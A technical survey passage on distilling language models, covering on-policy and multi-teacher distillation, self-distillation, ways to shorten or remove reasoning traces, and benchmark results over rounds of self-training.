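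This distillation stage took only 40 to 50 steps. On the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, a test in which a model judges open-ended answers, 52 steps raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 80.7 after 160 steps. On creative writing the two methods scored almost the same, at 71.0 and 71.2. The difference in computation may be larger than the difference in steps, because Yang and colleagues used 512 answers per step for distillation and 2,048 in their standard preference training. In a separate run on mathematics alone, the two methods differed little. Distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, and GRPO raised it to 91.0 in 25.

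DeepSeek went further with its next large model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation entirely replaced the stage in which the previous model had practised many kinds of task together. The developers first trained separate specialists, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own area. They also trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort by varying the length penalty and the space available for the answer. More than ten teachers then taught one student, with the loss

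$$L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta \,\|\, p_i\big),$$

where $p_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The specialist that matters depends on the task, so the mathematics model guides the student on mathematics and the coding model on code.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning at several effort levels on general tasks, coding tasks and agentic tasks, which involve many steps with tools, such as searching the web. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, this produced one teacher for each combination of three areas and three effort levels, and the company distilled all nine into a single model. When the student works on a coding task at low effort, the low-effort coding teacher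 scores its attempt. The finished model can therefore reason briefly or at length on request without a separate set of weights for each setting.

Smaller developers have since adopted this approach. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a merger of seven specialists and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) one of four, mostly for different kinds of coding and tool use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of just two, an agentic expert and an expert in helpful and safe conversation.

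| Model | Month in 2026 | Teachers | Tokens scored at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March | 3 | The one written |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June | More than 10 | Whole vocabulary |
| Kimi K3 | July | 9 | The one written, reward clipped |
| Motif 3 | August | 7 | The one written |
| IQuest-Q1 | October | 4 | The one written, reward clipped |
| Beam | November | 2 | Whole vocabulary |

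The last column reflects a disagreement about how to handle noise. DeepSeek's developers found that scoring only the written token often made training unstable, so they compare probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Storing that many numbers for every position would be impractical, so they save the teacher's last internal state, recompute the probabilities as needed, and sort the training samples so that only one teacher's output layer is in memory at a time. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that Moonshot found no benefit from comparing only the most probable tokens. Moonshot and IQuest clip the scores, which takes fewer computing resources and stops a single extreme score, such as the −3.00 in the example, from dominating an update.

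Researchers also disagree about whether merging needs fresh student text. DeepSeek's report says that its method avoids the losses that often come with averaging the specialists' weights or training on everything at once. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on text from another source did as well, and averaging the weights recovered most of the gains. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that collecting the student's answers once, in advance, is often better. That would keep the benefit of training on the student's own mistakes and avoid much of the computation that constant sampling requires.

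### A teacher with the same weights

Nemotron's teachers were earlier versions of the student. Self-distillation can also use the current version as the teacher, if the teacher has information that the student lacks. In the simplest arrangement, the teacher's prompt includes a worked solution and the student's doesn't. Both process the student's answer, and the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives different probabilities where the answer goes wrong. The student learns to match those probabilities from the question alone.

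In STaR's rationalization, the model with the hint wrote the training text. Here the student writes the text, and the teacher, which has the hint, only scores it. The teacher's scores could still reward a step that makes sense only to someone who has seen the solution.

According to *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), two recent methods, OPSD and SDFT, typically get worked solutions from an outside teacher, and a third, SDPO, from repeated sampling and filtering. The paper's own method, SD-Zero, needs only final answers, as STaR does. The extra information its teacher gets is the student's whole attempt and whether it was right.

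The method has two phases:

1. The model answers a question several times and a program checks the answers. After a correct attempt, the prompt continues with "Let me rephrase the above solution." After a wrong one, it continues with a sentence saying that the response is not correct and that the model will start over. The developers keep the successful revisions, about 6,000 in all, and fine-tune the model both to revise a given attempt and to write the whole sequence, first attempt included, from the question alone.
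2. A frozen copy of this model becomes the reviser. The student answers a new question once. The reviser reads the complete answer, the verdict and the same sentence, then gives its probabilities for each token of the answer. The student trains towards them with reverse KL.

SD-Zero turns a single right-or-wrong verdict into a correction for every token. He and colleagues compared it with other methods using the same 15,000 questions and equal computation. The scores are averages over eight math and code tests.

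| Method | Qwen3 4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| Copying R1's solutions | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Self-distillation with worked solutions (SDFT) | 51.2 | 43.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| SD-Zero, first phase only | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| SD-Zero | 60.3 | 51.5 |

The gains over the original models are 10.5 and 10.4 percentage points, or more than a fifth in relative terms. Most of the improvement came from the first phase, ordinary fine-tuning on filtered text. The distillation phase added 2.7 and 1.2 points and made answers about half as long, because the student no longer had to write a failed attempt before a good one. Pass@8 also rose, so the method did more than make existing successes more frequent. Copying R1's solutions barely improved these models, perhaps because they had already been trained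 extensively.

The reviser can improve too. When He and colleagues replaced the frozen reviser with the newly trained student after one pass through the data, accuracy rose by at least 3 more points. This is a small amplify-then-distill loop in which the amplification comes from the reviser knowing how the last attempt turned out.

### When the teacher's corrections fail

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher giving useful probabilities after text that it would not have written. Li, Hou and colleagues measured how useful those probabilities are, without training either model, by letting a teacher replace a student's tokens as the student wrote. The student was a 1.7B Qwen model that solved 28.4 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, and the teacher was a 4B model that solved 76.9 per cent. The two models favoured different next tokens at about 14 per cent of positions. Using the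 teacher's token at about 90 per cent of those positions, roughly 408 times per answer, raised the student's accuracy to 74.5 per cent.

Far fewer corrections also helped. About 23 replacements at random places where teacher and student disagreed gave 36.1 per cent, and choosing the places where their distributions differed most added another 18 percentage points. A single replacement in a failed answer raised the chance of success only from 9.9 to 11.3 per cent.

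Training captured only part of this advantage. By the end, the student agreed with the teacher at about 35 per cent of the places where they had originally differed, but new disagreements had appeared, equal to about 13 per cent of the original number. In several pairs of models, agreement kept rising while accuracy stalled or fell. A falling distillation loss is therefore weak evidence that the student is getting better at the task.

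A teacher's own scores can also overstate its reliability on student text. Ma and colleagues found that a teacher could be much less accurate when continuing a student's partial solution than when solving the same problem from the beginning, even if it took over early. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher better at solving whole problems but did little to fix this weakness. So they trained it to continue the student's partial solutions and rewarded it for reaching the right answer.

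The prepared teacher then scored the tokens and briefly took over the writing when its most likely next word was one such as "wait" and the student's top five included no such word. The 1.7B student reached 47.7 per cent, against 39.4 with standard on-policy distillation. An earlier method that used takeovers with an ordinary teacher scored 45.4, so about 6 of the 8.3 points gained appear to come from the takeovers and the remaining 2.3 from preparing the teacher.

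A teacher with higher test scores can be the worse choice. Hong and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters as students and tested two teachers for each. One was a model of the student's own size that had been through more reinforcement learning, and the other was a larger distilled model from DeepSeek. The larger teachers scored higher but improved the students very little, while the same-size teachers produced substantial gains.

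The explanation seems to lie partly in what the teachers correct. The strongest corrections from the same-size teachers fell more often at the start of sentences and at points where the reasoning changes direction. Those from the larger teachers fell more often on digits and technical details in mid-sentence. Hong and colleagues also measured whether the corrections work together. If $g(s)$ is the change in weights that the correction at position $s$ asks for, they compute

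$$C = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g(s)]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert g(s)\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 when all the changes are identical and 0 when they cancel out. A teacher can disagree strongly with the student at many points and still barely move it, because the changes oppose each other or because the student's weights respond weakly to them.

A weak student can also get worse. An update that brings it closer to the teacher at one point changes its behaviour elsewhere, and may lead it to attempt reasoning it cannot carry through in its next answers. The teacher then has to score incoherent text, which makes the next update worse. Hong and colleagues found that copying teacher text first could prevent this. In tests on AIME problems with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, copying did not significantly raise accuracy immediately, but enough of it allowed later on-policy distillation to produce large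 gains. Copying is therefore better seen as preparation for correction than as an alternative to it.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

The reverse KL is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student that learned perfectly from one fixed teacher would match it and then stop changing, even on problems the teacher gets wrong. Li, Hou and colleagues looked at 16 attempts on problems that the student could solve and the teacher could not. The student got five right alone and three with the teacher's corrections. The sample is tiny, but the objective predicts a drop like this.

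Several teachers can together produce a student that is better overall than any of them. Nemotron's mathematics teacher had no reinforcement learning, so it was a weak teacher for most purposes, but it was a good one for mathematics. A student that only matched each specialist in its own subject would still have a higher average score than any of them.

Adding a reward for correct answers removes the limit in principle, because the student can earn reward by solving problems its teacher fails. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the developers of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash model allow for mixing this reward with the one from the teacher. Motif's developers turn off the reward for correct answers during merging. Nemotron's developers leave it out of the distillation stage and return to reinforcement learning afterwards.

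Reward extrapolation tries to go further using only the teacher. The idea comes from a 2026 paper called *Learning beyond Teacher*, which, as Hong and colleagues describe it, treats on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference, for example the teacher before its own reinforcement learning. The reward is $\log(p/\pi_0)$, which is high for tokens that the teacher's training made more likely. If a factor $\lambda$ multiplies this reward, the best student is

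$$q^*(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a\mid s)\left(\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives the teacher's own probabilities. A larger $\lambda$ moves the student further in the direction that training moved the teacher. Suppose there are two possible next steps, and reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of the right one from 20 to 40 per cent. With $\lambda = 2$, the student's target is 64 per cent. If training had instead lowered the teacher's probability from 40 to 20 per cent, the target would be about 9 per cent. The formula enlarges the teacher's errors as well as its improvements, so the result still needs checking against known answers.

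## How much of the reasoning can be shortened or removed?

A model can become faster without becoming smaller if it writes fewer tokens. Developers have trained models to answer some kinds of questions with no reasoning trace, and many others with a trace about half the usual length. These cuts often reduce accuracy on hard mathematics, and complexity theory gives a reason to expect that some problems need intermediate steps.

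### Training on the answers alone

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on the trace and the answer together. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, left out the trace. (The title borrows psychologists' names for deliberate and automatic thinking.) They used Llama 2 70B as both teacher and student, and needed no answer key:

1. The model answers each question with a slow method that writes intermediate text.
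2. A program keeps an answer only if it wins a vote over several attempts, or if it survives a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the options.
3. The program deletes the intermediate text.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model to go straight from the question to the answer.

The slow method depended on the task. For puzzles about letters and coins, the model first rephrased the question in more detail. For trivia questions with a misleading opinion in the prompt, it first rewrote the prompt without the opinion. To judge which of two answers was better, it listed criteria, scored both answers on each, and averaged the scores. For GSM8K it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

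| Task (per cent correct) | Direct answer, before | Slow method | Direct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Judging answers (agreement with people) | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

The speed gain was largest for judging, where the slow method wrote about 2,100 tokens per verdict and the trained model wrote four. The trained model's verdicts also matched people's more often than the slow method's did, probably because the filter dropped every verdict that changed when the two answers swapped places. Swapping the answers changed the slow method's verdict on 30 per cent of pairs and the trained model's on 12 per cent.

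On the letter puzzle, the student scored far higher than its teacher, but much of that lead came from practice at the task. Training on the model's direct answers, with the same filter but without the slow method, gave a score of 69.5 per cent. On the coin puzzle, a hint such as "Flip means reverse" raised the untrained model's score from 56 to 67 per cent. The main difficulty in these puzzles seems to be working out what the question means. Once the model has learned that through training, it needs little computation to answer.

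Training clearly failed to improve the model's performance in mathematics. Only 56.8 per cent of the 7,461 training answers were correct, which may partly explain the result.

### Removing the working a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model that wrote out all its working and shortened the working during training. To multiply 12 by 34, the model computes 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, then adds them to get 408. The digits run backwards because that makes them easier to predict, so the training text is "8 4 + 0 6 3" followed by the answer, "8 0 4". The next stage drops the first 8 and trains the model to begin at the 4. Further stages drop one more token each, until the answer follows the question immediately. If $x$ is the question, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the working and $y$ the answer, the loss after removing $s$ tokens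 is

$$L_s = -\log p_\theta(y, z_{s+1},\dots,z_m \mid x).$$

The experiments removed eight tokens of working per pass through the training data, and training failed easily. Removing 16 per pass stopped it from converging. Of two runs that differed only in their random seed, one learned nine-digit multiplication without writing out the working and the other never did. Removing tokens from the end of the working instead of the beginning gave much worse results. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because later steps depend on earlier ones, and the network has only a few positions left in which to compute the later steps.

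| Task and model (per cent correct) | Full working | Working removed gradually | Trained without working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100 | 95 | 1 |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 41 | 30 | 13 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 31 | 28 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 68 | 51 | 38 |

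GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing out the usual 246 tokens of intermediate steps, and did so about 11 times as fast. With 11-digit numbers it could not drop all the steps, but a version that dropped some of them still got more than 70 per cent right at four times the speed.

Gradual removal lost more on word problems, keeping 13 of the 30 points that the working adds for Mistral and only 3 of 46 for Phi-3. The working in this dataset was also very short, about 24 tokens for a typical test problem, so these results are weak evidence about traces of thousands of tokens like R1's. At eight tokens per pass, removing an 8,000-token trace would take 1,000 passes through the data.

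The last column helps to explain the failure in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Mistral has a tenth as many parameters as their model, but it reached 38 per cent after training on about 378,000 problems with answers but no working. More and better data can therefore improve direct answers a good deal, though the same model still does far better with working. Removing the working also means that people can no longer read it to see how the model reached its answer.

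### Why some steps resist removal

Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed number of layers in sequence. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on another's result has to happen in a later layer. Writing a token gets around this limit because the model feeds that token back into the first layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so with 246 tokens of working it can carry a calculation through nearly 3,000 layers in sequence, compared with 12 before the first digit of the answer if it writes no working.

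Multiplication can fit into so few layers because its parts are largely independent. The network can multiply every pair of digits at the same time, which leaves only the additions.

A long chain of dependent operations is harder. Suppose a list gives successive rearrangements of five cups in a row, and the task is to find where each cup ends up. A solver can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, rather than work through the list in order. The shuffling task that Christiano and colleagues used works in much the same way. Combining 1,024 rearrangements takes ten levels of work and combining a million takes about 20, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed. For any given transformer, some lists should therefore be too long to answer without writing anything down.

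This conclusion rests on an unproved assumption. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of moderate size can solve, using gates that count their inputs. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A fixed-depth shortcut for five cups would make all of NC¹ part of TC⁰, which most researchers doubt, although such shortcuts are known for four cups. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that written steps remove the restriction. A fixed-depth transformer that writes $T$ steps can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve.

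The theory describes what happens as problems grow, but doesn't predict which problems a particular model will fail to solve. Multiplication is in TC⁰ at every length, so GPT-2 Small probably struggled with 11-digit numbers because of its size or training. Most grade-school problems take only a few steps, so a model with dozens of layers might in principle solve them without writing any steps down.

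The theory also doesn't require the steps to be words. Some newer methods feed the network's internal numbers back into it instead of a written token, which keeps the sequence of steps but drops the text. *SIM-CoT* (2025) lists several, including Coconut, which trains these hidden steps using only the final answer. SIM-CoT gives each hidden step a training target, which makes training more stable.

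### Shortening the trace instead

Developers of reasoning models more often keep the trace and make it shorter. Long-to-short training starts with a model that reasons at length and uses it to produce one that reasons briefly. Moonshot AI tried four ways of doing this for its Kimi k1.5 model in January 2025:

- It averaged the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one.
- It sampled eight answers to each question and fine-tuned on the shortest correct one, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a preference for brevity.
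- It trained the model to prefer the shortest correct answer to longer ones.
- It added a further stage of reinforcement learning with a length penalty and a tighter limit on tokens.

The length penalty compares the attempts at one question. If attempt $i$ has length $\ell_i$, let

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}.$$

A correct attempt gets $\lambda_i$ added to its usual reward, so correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens get an extra +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong attempt gets $\lambda_i$ or zero, whichever is lower, so it receives no bonus for being short.

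The long-reasoning version of Kimi k1.5 scored 96.2 per cent on MATH-500 and 77.5 per cent on AIME 2024. The short-reasoning version scored 1.6 points lower on MATH-500, at 94.6, and 16.7 points lower on AIME, the harder test, at 60.8. Its AIME score was still more than six times as high as GPT-4o's.

*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* presents a method that shortens traces without rewarding brevity. A frozen copy of the model writes a full trace $r$ and an answer. A program cuts the trace at a random point, leaving $\bar r$. The model reads only $\bar r$ and learns to give the answer the same probabilities as the frozen copy, which has read the whole trace:

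$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,r)\,\|\,q_\theta(y\mid x,\bar r)\big).$$

In this form of self-distillation, the teacher is given the rest of the trace, which the student lacks. The loss covers only the answer, but the trained models also wrote shorter traces when they were allowed to keep reasoning. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens, before and after training on questions of the same kind as the test. Countdown questions require a calculation that reaches a target number, and Dolci is a set of harder mathematics questions.

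| Test | Accuracy (per cent) | Average tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5 → 93.6 | 783 → 247 |
| MATH-500 | 91.4 → 91.2 | 2,810 → 1,570 |
| Countdown | 84.9 → 81.3 | 1,209 → 660 |
| Dolci | 34.2 → 24.2 | 6,915 → 3,328 |

On GSM8K and MATH-500, the model used fewer tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit was larger when a strict limit cut the reasoning off. With a limit of 256 tokens, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 54.7 to 86.3 per cent. On Dolci, the model lost nearly a third of its correct answers at the full limit, although the paper calls the differences at that limit trivial. The token savings on Dolci may also be overstated, because the average covers only solved problems and falls if the model stops solving the longest ones. The developers also chose which checkpoint to report by its score on the test questions, which probably makes the method look slightly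 better than it is.

The choice of training questions matters too. A copy of the same model, trained on GSM8K questions, scored 39.3 per cent on Dolci, five points above the original. The original came close to the token limit on many of these problems, so the copy may have finished more of them by writing less. But on MATH-500, where the original usually stayed well below the limit, the copy scored 86.2 per cent, compared with 91.4 for the original.

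### Deep Cogito's models

*Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), an announcement from the company Deep Cogito, describes a loop that amplifies a model's ability with methods such as reasoning, checking and repeated sampling, then distils the result. The company kept the reasoning traces in these first models fairly short, partly because it finds short ones easier to distil.

Deep Cogito released its larger models in July. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that the largest, with 671 billion parameters, matched a May 2025 update of R1 with reasoning traces 60 per cent shorter. The company says training its eight models cost under $3.5 million, including more than a thousand experiments. It built the first ones on pretrained Llama and Qwen models, so it didn't have to pay for their pretraining.

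The company measured these results itself. It attributes them to the loop, which it says distils search back into the weights and gives the model a better "intuition" for which line of reasoning to follow. It also claims that the method is not limited by the abilities of the people or models that supervise it. Neither announcement includes an experiment that tests these claims. They give no scores from successive rounds and no comparison with a model trained on the same data without the loop.

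The shorter traces may have a simpler cause. When training its largest model, Deep Cogito gave feedback on the reasoning as well as the final answer, to discourage "meandering". That feedback alone could shorten traces, much as Moonshot's length penalty does.

The company trained the other three July models mainly to give better direct answers. It says distilling without the reasoning traces is "not useful", which fits Yu and colleagues' result on mathematics, but it doesn't explain what it did instead. It cites AlphaGo as a precedent, though even AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 rating points weaker without search.

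### More attempts in the same time

A fast model that is less accurate per attempt than a slow one can still do better in the same amount of time, because it can make more attempts. Suppose a teacher has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, while its student has a 40 per cent chance but can make four attempts in the time the teacher takes to make one. If the attempts are independent, the student finds at least one correct answer on $1-0.6^4$, or 87 per cent, of the problems. It still needs a verifier or a vote to choose among its answers.

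Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Slow, Fast*, tested this idea by distilling small Llama transformers into Mamba models. A transformer uses every earlier token to write the next one, while Mamba uses a running summary of fixed size, which makes it much faster on long texts and large batches. The students' single answers to mathematics problems were less accurate than their teachers'. But given the same amount of time, the students could overtake the teachers both in the share of problems solved at least once and in accuracy after choosing one answer from several attempts. Their speed came from the Mamba design and didn't require fewer parameters or shorter traces.

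### The falling price of a fixed score

These savings should make a given level of performance cheaper, and prices have fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

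Distillation is only one possible reason for a fall in the cost of an answer, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the price of each. The price per token falls when chips improve, when software serves more users on each chip, and when competition forces companies to accept lower profits. It also falls when a smaller model reaches the same score, but that score may come from better pretraining data or the model's own reinforcement learning as much as from a teacher's traces. To measure distillation's contribution, researchers would have to train the same starting model with and without it, then run both on the same hardware.

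## How many rounds of self-training help?

Most published self-training loops get their largest gain in the first round and improve little by the third. ReST-EM, for example, gained less than a point on MATH in its third round. But a few runs have kept improving for longer by adding search or giving the model steadily harder problems.

Five studies allow a comparison. *EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) retrains three models on mathematics problems the models had failed. *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) runs STaR, ReST-EM and its own method, HSIR, on medical questions. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) covers formal proofs, and *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies tree search to competition mathematics. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) studies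 small networks that do arithmetic.

| Method | Model | Task | Verifier | Problem supply | Rounds | Before the loop → after each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCoT | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | Six mathematics tests | Answer key | Fixed: problems it had failed | 3 | 63.6 → 64.3 → 66.7 → 65.8 |
| EvoCoT | Qwen2.5 7B | Same | Same | Same | 3 | 51.2 → 52.2 → 53.5 → 52.9 |
| EvoCoT | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | Same | Same | 3 | 19.5 → 20.2 → 20.4 → 19.3 |
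| STaR | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Medical questions | Answer key | Fixed: about 8,300 | 5 | 38.1 → 36.0 → 37.8 → 38.5 |
| ReST-EM | Same | Same | Same | Same | 5 | 38.1 → 41.6 → 42.8 → 45.5 |
| HSIR | Same | Same | Same | Same | 5 | 38.1 → 45.3 → 46.5 → 46.6 |
| OptProver | 7B prover | Optimization theorems | Proof checker | Fixed: about 60,000 | 2 | 13.3 → 28.8 after both |
| rStar-Math, single answers | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH-500 | Answer key, code that must run | Fixed: 747,000 | 4 | 58.8 → 69.6 → 73.6 → 75.8 → 78.4 |
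| rStar-Math, with search | Same, plus step scorer | Same | Same | Same | 4 | – → 75.2 → 86.6 → 87.0 → 89.4 |
| Addition, digits reversed | 14M network | Longer sums | None | Unlimited, one digit longer each round | About 84 | 16 → 100 digits |
| Addition, normal order | 14M network | Longer sums | Length of answer | Same | 60 | 10 → 70 digits |
| Multiplication | Five 14M networks | Longer products | Vote, length of answer | Unlimited, slightly longer each round | 31 | 5×5 → 9×9 digits |

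The scores are percentages, except in the last three rows, which give the size of the numbers the networks could handle. The medical rows show the first three of the five rounds.

### Early plateaus

EvoCoT targets problems that a model still can't solve after ordinary reinforcement learning. After GRPO training on GSM8K and MATH, Qwen2.5 7B failed 8.8 per cent of the GSM8K training problems and 22.0 per cent of the MATH ones. Nearly every attempt at such a problem earns a reward of zero, so further GRPO training teaches the model very little.

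Liu and colleagues took problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts and showed it the correct answers, much as STaR does in rationalization. The model wrote traces leading to each answer, and a filter kept the traces from which the model could derive the answer. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model at first only had to finish a nearly complete trace. The researchers then removed steps one at a time from the end of the trace until the model was working from the question alone. The updated model wrote new traces for the next round.

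Two of the three models peaked after the second round and then slipped by less than a point. These averages give six tests equal weight, although some are very small. Qwen's rise of 2.3 points came mostly from gaining the equivalent of three problems each on AIME, which has 30 problems, and AMC, another American competition, which has 40. Its score on the MATH test fell from 79.7 to 76.5, although the share of MATH training problems it could solve rose from 78.0 to 82.7 per cent. Neither Qwen's rise nor its later dip is therefore strong evidence. Llama's decline in the third round is more convincing because it appears on the larger tests. Its score fell from 80.5 to 73.3 on GSM8K and from 23.8 to 20.4 on MATH.

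All three models had also been through reinforcement learning before the first round. This had already raised Qwen's average from 40.3 to 51.2. EvoCoT therefore measures what a few rounds can add after much of the easier improvement has happened. It also had a limited supply of problems, and about a tenth of those left unsolved in every round had wrong answers in the dataset.

The medical comparison began with less capable models. Zhong and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then ran STaR and ReST-EM on questions with answers but no traces. The questions imitate the American medical licensing exam and have four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. After three rounds, STaR had barely got back to its starting score, while ReST-EM, which draws ten solutions per question instead of one, had gained 7.4 points. Over five rounds, both methods' scores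 peaked and then declined. The researchers suspect overfitting, since most of the solutions that pass the filter come from easy questions.

HSIR makes two changes to ReST-EM. The first produces more correct solutions to hard questions. A model sometimes reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one. HSIR looks for the point in a failed trace where the model stated the right answer, cuts the rest and has the model answer immediately. Among questions that the Qwen models had failed ten times out of ten, nearly 70 per cent had at least one trace that could be corrected this way. The second change is a filter that uses the network's internal activity to detect and remove repetitive traces.

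In the first round, rescuing traces without the filter gave 44.5 per cent, the filter without rescued traces gave 42.7, and the two together gave 45.3. The rescue depends on the answer key, and a model that switches between four options will sometimes name the right one by luck, so some weak reasoning probably gets through. HSIR still improved in all five rounds, but by less and less. Its first three gains were 7.2, 1.2 and 0.1 points. By then, it had exactly matched a model trained on R1's own traces for the whole question set.

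A model can keep its score on the training task while getting worse at other tasks. Zhong and colleagues also tested IRPO, a method that trains on pairs of right and wrong attempts. Over three rounds of training on GSM8K, a 7B Qwen model stayed at about 91 to 92 per cent on that test. Its accuracy on the medical questions, which it had not trained on, fell from 52.6 per cent after the first round to 48.4 and then 41.3. With a version of HSIR that also uses pairs, accuracy on the medical questions stayed close to 53.5 per cent throughout.

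OptProver shows that gains can shrink even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Its verifier, Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. The model was already strong at proving olympiad problems and was then trained on undergraduate optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function. In each round, it tried to prove theorems from Lean's mathematical library and about 7,000 translated problems, then trained on the proofs it found. It also trained on existing formal proofs from two textbooks. After two rounds, its pass@1 on 400 test problems had risen from 13.25 to 28.75 per cent, and its pass@32 from 32 to 50 per cent.

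Li and colleagues report that the first round produced the largest gain and each later round added less. They suggest that the model learns to solve the easy and moderate problems in the first round, which leaves the hard ones. Some of the early gain may also have come from learning the definitions of a new subject, which a model needs to do only once. But the model had not reached its limit. Another kind of training, which taught it to avoid valid steps that don't lead to a solution, raised pass@1 to 37.75 per cent and pass@32 to 55.25 per cent.

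### Four rounds with search

rStar-Math comes closest to the method used in board games. For each training problem, a tree search builds solutions one step at a time. A step consists of a line of explanation and some Python code, and the search discards it if the code doesn't run. As in the Hex search, the result of each finished solution, here +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, counts towards every step along the way, and a step's value is the average. A step that appears in twelve correct solutions and four wrong ones, for example, gets $(12-4)/16 = 0.5$. The model then trains on the two correct solutions to each problem with the highest average step values.

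A second network learns to score steps. The averages are too noisy to serve as exact marks, but they can usually separate good steps from bad ones. Guan and colleagues therefore trained the scorer on pairs. Each pair continues the same partial solution with a high-value step $s^+$ that led to a right answer and a low-value step $s^-$ that led to a wrong one. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(s^+) - r(s^-)\big),$$

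where $r$ is the scorer's mark and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability that $s^+$ is better. From the third round on, the scorer guided the search that produced the training data.

| Round | Training problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | AIME 2024, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 21.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 62.2 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 26.7 |

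The first two columns of percentages show how much of the training set the search could solve in each round, and the last column shows how the newly trained model did without search. On AIME, the number of problems the model solved rose from zero out of 30 to one, three, five and then eight, with no sign of slowing. On MATH-500, the gains were 10.8, 4.0, 2.2 and 2.6 points. Although the last three gains were much smaller than the first, they removed 13, 8 and 11 per cent of the remaining errors.

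Not all of this came from repeating the loop. In the first round, a much larger 236-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, so that round was ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher. The final 7B model scored higher than this teacher on MATH-500 (78.4 to 75.3) and AIME, but lower on AMC and GSM8K. In the fourth round, Guan and colleagues also allowed the search up to 128 attempts at unsolved problems instead of 16, so some of that round's additional solutions came from extra computation.

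Most of the improvement with search comes from the scorer. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round model and replaced only its scorer with the final one, the score on MATH-500 rose from 75.2 to 87.0. Using the final model as well raised it to 89.4. In the TS-LLM experiment, retraining the value model produced about half of the gain with search.

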